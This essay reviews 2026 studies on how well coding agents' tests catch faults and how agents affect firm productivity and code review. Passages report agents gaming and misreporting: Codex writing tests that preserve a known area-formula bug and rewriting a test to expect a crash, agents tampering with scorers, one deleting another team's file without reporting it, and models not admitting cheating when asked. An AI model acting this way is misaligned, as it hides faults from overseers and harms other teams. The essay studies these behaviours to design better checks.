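If no person reads the code or tries the product, tests have to show whether it works, and an agent can write hundreds of them in about 20 minutes. But in FeatureArc, agents' work was hardly more likely to be correct when their own tests had passed. Several studies from 2026 help explain why. Agents' tests are often better than people's at detecting when working code later breaks, but much less useful for checking whether new code is correct.

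### A fully covered function that loses a cent

This five-line Python function splits a bill in the restaurant app. It works in cents and returns an empty list if there are no diners.

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    if people < 1:
        return []
    share = round(total / people)
    return [share] * people
```

Suppose an agent writes two tests. One splits €60.00 among four people and expects €15.00 each. The other enters zero people and expects an empty list.

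Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is 100% here. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. This function makes one decision, whether there is less than one diner, and the tests produce both a yes and a no, so branch coverage is also 100%. The function still splits €100.00 into three shares of €33.33. The tests miss this because neither uses a bill that doesn't divide evenly.

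The mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and the tests kill a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

mutation score = mutants killed / all usable mutants

If the tool changes the division to a multiplication, the €60.00 test fails and kills the mutant. If it changes "people < 1" to "people < 2", both tests still pass, because neither covers a single diner. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that these make up 5 to 20% of mutants.

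Tests with high coverage can still have a low mutation score. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generated tests for one Java function reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants.

A high mutation score doesn't prove the program is correct either. Suppose one mutant of the bill function rounds every share down. To kill it, the agent adds a test that splits €20.00 among three people. The original function returns €6.67 per person and the mutant returns €6.66. If the agent copies the original's output into the test, the test kills the mutant and the score rises. But three shares of €6.67 add up to €20.01, so the test requires a wrong result.

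A test's value therefore also depends on the strength of its expectation. The stronger the expectation, the more wrong results it rejects. The table shows three possible expectations for splitting a €100.00 bill among three diners.

| What the test expects | Verdict on three shares of €33.33 |
|---|---|
| a list of three shares | accepts |
| exactly €33.33 each | accepts |
| shares that add up to €100.00 | rejects |

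A test that checks only for a list of three shares is weak. Requiring exactly €33.33 each is as strict as a test can be, since it allows only one result, but that result is wrong. Only checking that the shares add up to €100 catches the missing cent. That check would also accept shares of €98, €1 and €1, so a careful tester would add that no two shares may differ by more than a cent.

### How agents' tests compare with people's

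In open-source projects, agents test standard boundary values more often than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared Python tests from agents' pull requests with tests written by people. Null inputs, which stand for a missing value, appeared in 13.4% of the agents' tests and 8.3% of the people's. Zero appeared in 27.7% and 11.2%, and empty collections in 14.9% and 8.1%.

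The program that counted these values only detected them when they were written directly in a function call. If someone stored an empty list in a variable and passed the variable instead, the program missed it. It also found no negative numbers in either group, probably because Python's parser reads −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, while the program searched for the single value −1. The study is good evidence that agents habitually try zero and null, but weak evidence about how thorough either group is.

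*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, November 2026) measured thoroughness more directly, by running the tests. The researchers removed the human tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three coding agents write new ones. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The researchers had another model list the important edge cases for each project and measured how many the tests covered. They also replaced every function with one that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed. All figures in the table are percentages, and large projects have 5,000 to 10,000 lines.

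| Measure | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.6 | 91.3 | 87.3 | 76.2 |
| Mutation score | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.4 | 62.5 |
| Mutation score, large projects | 75.2 | 64.7 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Edge cases covered | 88.5 | 84.1 | 71.8 | 46.1 |
| Edge cases covered, large projects | 81.5 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 43.1 |
| Tests that pass on empty functions | 13.5 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 10.7 |

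Overall, the agents did much better than the people who wrote the original tests. This is strong evidence for automation, because many companies would be glad to have tests as thorough as those of an average open-source project. However, the agents' lead in mutation score shrank on larger projects, and Codex lost its lead. The largest projects in the study were about a hundredth the size of OpenAI's million-line product.

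The agents may also have remembered some of the human tests from training. The researchers renamed parts of the code to make this less likely, but in several runs Codex wrote that it knew the library or its published tests.

More importantly, the study treated the existing code as correct. The agents' tests had to pass on that code, and the mutation score measured how well they detected changes to it. A suite with a high score would catch the error if someone later broke a working discount in the restaurant app, but it might not reveal a discount that had been wrong from the start.

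### Lost tests and unread files

Agents were less reliable when they translated existing tests into another language. Companies that move old software to a new language need translated tests to show that its behaviour hasn't changed. Pasternak and colleagues gave the agents 50 C++ projects, each with human-written tests and a Rust version of the code, and asked them to translate the tests.

The average mutation score fell only from 56% for the human tests to about 50% for the translations, but the change varied widely between projects. The translated tests killed fewer mutants than the originals in 55% of the projects, and in the worst case the score fell by nearly 70%. Tests that the agents wrote from the Rust code alone almost always did at least as well as the agents' translations.

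Writing new tests instead doesn't fully solve the problem. An old test may be the only record of a special case that a user discovered years ago, and an agent that starts from the new code can't know about it. An agent could discover the case from the old test, but a bad translation can make that impossible.

To find out why some suites were weak, the researchers examined the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests. In 15.3% of the runs, the agent left relevant code unread or deliberately left out behaviour it should have tested. In one project, its tests used eight storage formats, but it had never opened the eight files that implemented them. In 55.7% of the runs, the agent did not try to measure coverage, so it had no measure of how much of the code its passing tests had skipped.

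### Which inputs and results the tests leave out

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) examined where the gaps are. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions. Prompting each model in four ways produced 14,320 sets of tests, of which 72% ran successfully and were suitable for scoring.

For each function, the researchers worked out which unusual inputs it could receive and checked whether any test used them. The tests used null in 34.8% of the cases where it was possible, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They used true and false more than 93% of the time. This is compatible with the finding from open-source projects, because agents can test null more often than people do and still leave it out for most functions that could receive it.

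Branch coverage doesn't reveal such a gap. Suppose a function starts by checking whether a diner's name is null or empty. One test with an empty name and another with "Anna" cover both outcomes of the check, so branch coverage is complete even though neither test uses null. If an agent later deleted the null check, both tests would still pass, and the app could crash whenever a name was null.

Error handling was the largest gap. When the researchers emptied the blocks of code that run after an error, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time. To reach such a block, a test often has to cause a failure on purpose, such as a lost connection to the payment provider.

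Shi and colleagues also measured whether the tests checked exact results. They changed the value that a function returned and recorded whether an expectation then failed. The tests detected 84% of these changes overall, including 90% for true-or-false results, 78% for numbers and 71% for collections. They did much worse on objects that hold several pieces of information. When the researchers made a function return an object of the right type with default contents, an expectation failed in only 53 of 163 cases. In the restaurant app, a test with this weakness would check that a refund exists but not that the amount is right.

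These models are weaker than the best ones of December 2026, and the study doesn't compare them with humans. It also counts a result as checked only if the test would detect a change from the current code, so its 84% doesn't measure how often the expected results are correct.

### When the test repeats the code's mistake

An agent can miss the lost cent by never testing a bill that doesn't divide evenly, or by testing one and accepting the wrong result.

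This can happen when the agent copies the expected result from the code's output. The test then passes despite the fault and fails if someone repairs the function.

An agent can make the same mistake without looking at the code. Suppose it reads "what each person owes, in whole cents" and concludes that it should round each share separately. It writes the function that way and works out the test's expected result by the same rule. The code and the test share the misreading, so rerunning the test will never expose it.

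*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, September 2026) measures separately how often tests miss the input that exposes a bug and how often they accept the wrong result. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for four sets of Python tasks. The researchers compared these programs with correct ones and kept the hardest fault to expose for each task and model, 6,066 in total. They then had a language model write tests for the faulty code.

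A test triggered a fault if its input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. It detected the fault only if the wrong result also failed the test's check. Tests selected by line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score triggered between 32 and 39% of the faults but detected only 1 to 2%.

Out of 100 such faults, then, more than 60 were missed because the tests included no input that would reveal them. For another 30 or more, the tests included such an input but accepted the wrong result, and they caught only one or two. Selecting tests by mutation score was hardly better than selecting them by coverage, which makes sense if most of the triggered faults go undetected because the tests' expected results are wrong.

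The detection rate would probably be higher for stronger models and for typical faults. Some of the programs also came from task descriptions that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. But the gap between triggering and detecting is too large for difficulty alone to explain, since the tests already included the inputs that triggered the faults.

Copying a test's expected results from the code does little harm if the code is correct, as the November study assumed it was. But such tests become misleading when an agent has just written the code and nobody knows yet whether it works.

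Sometimes the agent even recognises the mistake and keeps it. In 11.1% of the 675 Codex runs, Pasternak and colleagues found test expectations that preserved an error or no longer checked what they should. One project calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². The agent noted that this was a known error, then wrote a test that required an area of 8π for a radius of 2 instead of the correct 4π, and all 104 of its tests passed.

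In another project, the agent wrote a test that expected a particular error message when some inputs were missing. The program's check for missing inputs didn't catch them, and the program crashed later on a subtraction. The agent then changed the test to expect the crash.

The instructions encouraged both choices, because the agent wasn't allowed to change the code and had to finish with every test passing. Many companies have a similar rule that blocks any change with a failing test. An agent that finds a fault under such a rule needs a way to report it that doesn't count as failure.

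### Taking expectations from the specification

Faulty code can mislead whoever writes a test's expected result, so an obvious remedy is to hide the code. Hamidi and colleagues took inputs that had triggered a fault and had a model work out the expected result from the task description, without seeing the program.

For tests selected by mutation score, the detection rate rose from about 2% to about 8% on average, and from 1% to 29% in the best case. For tests selected by line or branch coverage, it didn't change. The researchers' explanation is that only the expectations had changed, not the inputs, but that was also true of the tests that improved. So the size of the benefit is uncertain.

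The tests selected by mutation score triggered 32% of the faults, so even the better detection rate, 8%, means that the new expectations caught only about one in four of the faults those tests triggered. Hiding the code prevents copying, but it can't correct a misreading of the description or supply a rule that the description leaves out.

In the bill example, this remedy should expose the missing cent. But for the refund after the discount, the model would have to pick a rule itself, and its test would enforce one the owner had never approved.

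Pasternak and colleagues tried a milder version of this remedy. They told Codex to take expected results from an explicit rule or a separate calculation, and not to change them just to match the output. In the same prompt, they told it to read every source file and measure coverage. On 41 projects, line coverage rose from 92.2 to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0 to 73.6%. These figures suggest that the agent skipped less code. They can't show whether it kept fewer wrong expected results, because a test that requires 8π for the circle also kills mutants.

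A person could check the expected results without reading any code. A restaurant owner who saw "€100.00, three people: €33.33, €33.33, €33.33" might well notice the missing cent, and would have a view on how the refund should work. This is much less work than a code review, at least if the agent shows only the unusual cases and not all 300 tests.

### Using mutants to find missing tests

An agent can use surviving mutants to find inputs its tests have missed. Wang and colleagues built a system called MutGen that gives a model a list of surviving mutants and asks for tests that would kill them. In one example, a function that checks dates accepts days 1 to 30 in April, but a mutant wrongly rejects day 1. Only a test that uses 1 April can kill this mutant. The model's usual tests missed it because they tried day 0, which both versions reject, and days in the middle of the month, which both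 accept.

With several rounds of feedback, MutGen's tests killed about 89% of the mutants on two sets of Java functions (204 functions in total). MutGen used Llama 3.3, now an old model, so current agents could probably do at least as well.

Simple planning may provide much of the same benefit. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of the possible cases when asked directly for tests, and in 66% when it first had to list the inputs, branches and errors it intended to cover. A round of feedback from mutants raised this only to 69%. Similarly, in Foresight-SWE, the stronger models avoided more defects when asked to look for special cases.

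Models can also create better mutants than a tool that changes symbols by fixed rules. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a correct Python function and its existing tests, and asked each model to add a subtle fault that would pass all of them. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether each fault was real. The models succeeded on 87.7% of the problems in one benchmark and 79.1% in another, while a standard mutation tool produced such faults 4.4% and 5.7% of the time. Each success reveals a specific missing test, so an agent could use these mutants to strengthen a test suite before changing the code.

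The existing suites in this experiment were small, with about eight tests per problem in one benchmark and three in the other. Finding a gap in a suite of several hundred tests would be harder.

Methods based on mutants mainly help with inputs that nobody tried, as do fuzzing and other ways of generating inputs. Mutant-based methods can also make a wrong expectation worse. MutGen has the model repair tests that fail on the current code and keeps only those that eventually pass. If the model wrote a test that correctly required three shares to add up to €100.00, that test would fail on the faulty bill function. MutGen would then have the model rewrite the one test that had found the fault, and would drop it if it still failed.

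### A different model as tester

A team could also have one model write the code and another write the tests. The best evidence that this would help comes from the Amazon study, where the GPT models were much less likely to accept a faulty program if a different model had written it. But that experiment tested models as judges of finished code, and they may behave differently when writing tests.

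Kiele and colleagues describe a related system, AdverTest, in which one agent writes mutants that target gaps in a test suite and another writes tests to catch them. It found more faults when tried on a collection of real Java bugs. This shows that giving agents opposing roles can help, but not how much of the benefit would come from using two different models.

Changing the model probably helps more with misreadings than with missed inputs. If one model rounds each share separately, another may round them so that they add up to the total. But all four models in the October study left out null, empty and negative values most often, and the three agents in the November study usually produced similarly good or bad translations of the same project. A second model from a different company may therefore miss the same inputs. It may also misread the same unclear sentence, and then both models will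 give the same answer even though the customer wanted something else.

### Keeping tests away from the agent they judge

Tests provide better evidence if the agent that writes the code can't see them. In an experiment, Kiele and colleagues asked models to produce faults. The models produced a fault that passed the existing tests on 87.7 and 79.1% of the problems when they could read the tests, but on only 12.2 and 23.0% when they couldn't. These figures measure what models can do when asked, not what they normally try to do. But an agent that keeps revising its code until the visible tests pass could also produce faulty code that passes them, without intending to.

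StrongDM's scenarios, which the team often stores outside the codebase, follow this principle. Hidden tests still need correct expectations, because if their author misunderstood the request, hiding the tests also makes that mistake harder to catch.

Agents also sometimes cheat on purpose or overstep limits they should respect. The security company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

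Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and going beyond what the agent was allowed to do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it. Because the rates cover all of these behaviors, they don't show how often agents tamper with tests.

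The large range means that a company can reduce the risk a lot by switching models. Even models from the same company differ, and Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. But a low rate can still matter at high volume. At 0.8%, an engineer whose agents merge 70 changes a week, as on the OpenAI team, would get a change from a cheating run about once every two weeks. The real figure may be lower, because ordinary work probably prompts cheating less often than scenarios that researchers designed to reveal it.

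Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a dependable safeguard. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge what they had done, they often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A company can instead run the important tests on a separate system and block the coding agent from editing them. But some tests have to change. If the restaurant's owner adopts a new refund rule, the old refund test will reject correct code. The agent can't finish the job unless the test is changed, but letting the agent edit it could also let it hide a fault. One solution is for the agent to propose the test change in a separate request, with the old and new expected amounts side by side, and for someone who knows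 the refund rule to approve it.

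## Code review and finished output in firms that use agents

Most companies still have people review the code that agents write. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports these results and notes that a company selling AI code review sponsored the survey. Data from companies where people still review agents' code can show how much of the gain in writing code reaches finished software.

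### 718 firms that adopted agents at different times

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They cover code changes, meetings, and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list planned and finished work.

Firms that use agents differ from other firms in many ways, so Chen and Stratton compared changes over time. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in September, the second firm's changes between those months show roughly how the first would have developed without agents. If pull requests rise by 25% at the first firm and by 5% at the second during that period, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. The method assumes that both firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen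 and Stratton find this plausible because the adoption date depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and trials take.

Coding assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works, had small effects. Agents increased lines of code added by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These are averages over whole firms, including engineers who rarely used agents.

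Finished work rose much less, if at all. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is running in the live product, and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. At most about half of the 23% increase in pull requests therefore reached finished work. These counts could miss a gain if each issue had become larger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found that the average didn't change. There was also no clear fall in the number of people firms employed.

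After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review held back the extra code. A longer queue would explain the delays, but not by itself why a larger share of changes needed revision. Either agents' changes contained more problems, or reviewers examined them more critically.

### From lines of code to releases

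*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an MIT-led study of more than 100,000 GitHub users, found a similar loss among individual developers. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The middle column covers agents that a developer supervises, and the last covers the output of agents that work alone and submit their own pull requests.

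| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

Together, these effects raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. The number of new apps grew in several large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

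Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a developer can put more improvements into each release without releasing more often. The large percentages also give a lot of weight to people who had previously done little. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like full-time engineers. And people often adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who started using Docker, a packaging tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. None of these caveats explains why the gain shrinks so much between code and release.

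Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, much of it human. They estimate that additional code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and integrating it (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

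1 / ∛(1 − θ + θ/*A*³)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it first receives 1% more input. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The limit disappears if agents can also do the later stages without human effort, so the model implies that companies have a strong incentive to remove people from review. It doesn't establish whether doing so is safe. Short of full automation, the model assumes, rather than shows, that an agent's output is worthless until a person has reviewed it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

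### Nineteen days without Fable 5

If better models ease the bottlenecks, developers should get less done when they lose access to the best one. Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access when a US export-control directive on 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. They regained access on 1 July.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the withdrawal of Fable 5 as a natural experiment, because the developers and their projects stayed the same and nobody had chosen the dates to suit their work. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had never used Fable 5.

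The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. After access returned, the developers named Fable 5 in only 27% of their pull requests, which dilutes the comparison. Adjusting for actual use raises the estimate to 2.7 points, but its confidence interval also includes zero.

Ordinary upgrades made no clear difference either. Across five of them, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across a set of six, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

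The merge rate had little room to rise, since developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests. It is also a poor measure of how code fares in review. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the developer who had opened them, and 90% of the sample had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore usually meant that the developer was satisfied with the code. If a better model had produced code that an outside reviewer would accept more readily, this study would hardly have detected the improvement.

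Hua compares one model with another, so the study doesn't measure the effect of using an agent versus not using one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) measures that effect in Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents in early 2026. It found that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents (interval 14.5 to 33.7%), an estimate based on the output of colleagues who never adopted them. The gain had not clearly faded after four months. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, including one of the two agents, but the result is close to Chen and Stratton's 23%.

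That 24% is for the number of merged changes, whereas Hua's main result concerns the share of changes that developers merge. If an engineer goes from ten pull requests a week to twelve and merges all of them in both cases, the number rises by 20% but the share stays the same. Adopting an agent seems to have raised the number considerably, and later switching to a better one added too little for Hua to detect.

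### METR's pilot on one fixed task

Merge counts can miss a gain that a controlled experiment would detect. On 30 November, METR published a pilot of such an experiment. According to its *Notas de investigación* (research notes), METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model-training script run faster.

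A comparison like this could show a large gain from Fable 5 even though Hua found no clear one. One reason is that the older model is weaker. In the SWE-Bench Pro scores that Hua collected, Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by 27 points but Opus 4.8 by only 11. The task also matters, because a script can nearly always be made a little faster, so a stronger model can do better. Hua suggests that in everyday work, developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. Both models then succeed, and the count of merged changes is the same whether the task took an hour or a day.

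A large gain on some tasks can also be a small gain overall. If a new model doubles a developer's speed on tasks that take 10% of their working time and leaves the rest unchanged, the developer can do about 5% more work in total, which is within Hua's interval for weekly merged changes. A large speed-up on hard, measurable tasks would therefore be compatible with Hua's result for a normal week.

Hua's merge counts also don't measure how much the work was worth. In a May survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable). The two can differ greatly. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make an individual researcher there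 more than twice as productive. That would be a very large gain, but far smaller than the increase in code.

### Why METR's repeat experiment became unreliable

METR's best-known productivity result is now out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on their own tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

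METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and explained in February 2026 why its results were unreliable (METR 2026). For ten developers from the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, and that interval also included zero.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

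Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, but if the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment shows no difference.

Some participants also ran several agents at once while working on something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data from its repeat experiment very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor argument against today's agents.

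### Has review become less careful?

When reviewers have twice as much to read, they may read less carefully. To test this, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who worked with agents tested somewhat more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer.

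This is good evidence against the simple claim that agents make the people around them lazy. It is weaker evidence that AI has no effect on review, because developers in the comparison group may have used AI to write or review code without leaving a public trace. The same problem led Demirer and colleagues to choose their comparison group from the year before. If the developers in this comparison group did use AI, it could be one of the wider trends.

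A study inside one company found a clearer change. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and found that the company was close to its goal in April 2026. Pull requests also became larger, and developers worked on more features and bug fixes relative to routine changes.

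Each reviewer's load doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rate of reverts and post-merge fixes stayed flat.

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, reviewers wrote more comments and reviews took longer. The two studies may describe different responses to the same increase in code. A firm can keep its standard of review and accept longer waits, or it can rely on software and quick approvals, as OpenAI's team did when it made human review optional. The software company seems to have moved towards the second approach, and its merged pull requests nearly doubled.

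Many reviews already appear to be shallow. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Companies that still require human approval may therefore get less protection from it than it appears to offer.

### What removing review would gain

Chen and Stratton's results fit two opposite conclusions. Review may be slow because agents' changes need human judgement, in which case removing it would let faults through. Or human review may be an unnecessary obstacle left over from when code was scarce, in which case removing it would recover the missing output.

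Reviewers find things that tests miss. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The larger share of changes needing revision at the firms Chen and Stratton studied also suggests this. But a revision can prevent a failure or merely satisfy a preference. Asking what happens with zero diners in the restaurant app may prevent it from displaying "Infinity", while asking for a different function name makes no difference to diners. Both requests lengthen the review, and counts of comments and revisions don't distinguish between them.

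The best evidence for removing people comes from the company that doubled its merged changes without a higher rate of reverts. But even at a constant fault rate, such as one in every 100 changes, merging twice as many changes exposes customers to twice as many new faults. Developers there also gained very little in old repositories and much more in those created since 2022. Old code tends to hold more discoverable special cases, so a good record based mainly on new code may not carry over to it.

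Removing reviewers might also raise output less than the delays suggest. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents raised pull requests by 23%, so output would have risen by only about 23% even if every additional change had gone straight into finished work. If Hua's sample is typical, developers on public GitHub already merge many of their own changes without anyone else's approval. Yet releases rose by only 30% in the MIT-led study, which also covers public GitHub projects. Something other than review by colleagues must be limiting releases, perhaps the time it takes to decide what to build and when it is ready.

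The case for removing review gets stronger as agents produce more. Engineers on OpenAI's team each handle 70 pull requests a week, and at that rate they can't wait for a careful human review of every one.

### The defect data that would settle it

A company could test whether human review is worth the delay by randomly assigning agents' changes either to the usual human review or to automated review alone, with the same tests for both. It would trace each failure in the live product to the change that caused it, and record how serious the failure was and how long it took to find. It would then compare the harm from any additional failures under automated review with the value of faster delivery.

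Such a trial has to be large. If 1% of reviewed changes cause a serious defect, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in a little over two months. It would then have to wait for defects to be found. In Foresight-SWE, the median time between the change that introduced a defect and the repair was 88 days, so a trial that stopped after a month would miss many of the defects it was meant to count.

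None of these studies assigned changes to review at random, and they have little data on defects. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that counting merged pull requests may miss declines in quality. Hua found that developers reverted 17 of 5,878 merged changes (0.3%) within 30 days, but this leaves out faults that developers fixed without a revert or had not yet noticed. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to measuring defects because it covers both reverts and later fixes. However, review at their company changed along with the tools, the size of the changes and the kind of work. Although the rates of reverts and fixes stayed flat, they can't show what would have happened with more careful review.

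The trial should also report results by type of change. Automated review might do as well as people on derivable cases, such as the missing cent, but worse on a refund rule that only the restaurant's owner can decide. A company could then have people review only the second kind. CodeRabbit, the sponsor of the LeadDev survey, already works roughly like this. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces and reinstates human review for engineers who ship risky changes without asking for it. Few other companies could check whether such a policy was working, since only 22% of the survey's respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach the live product.
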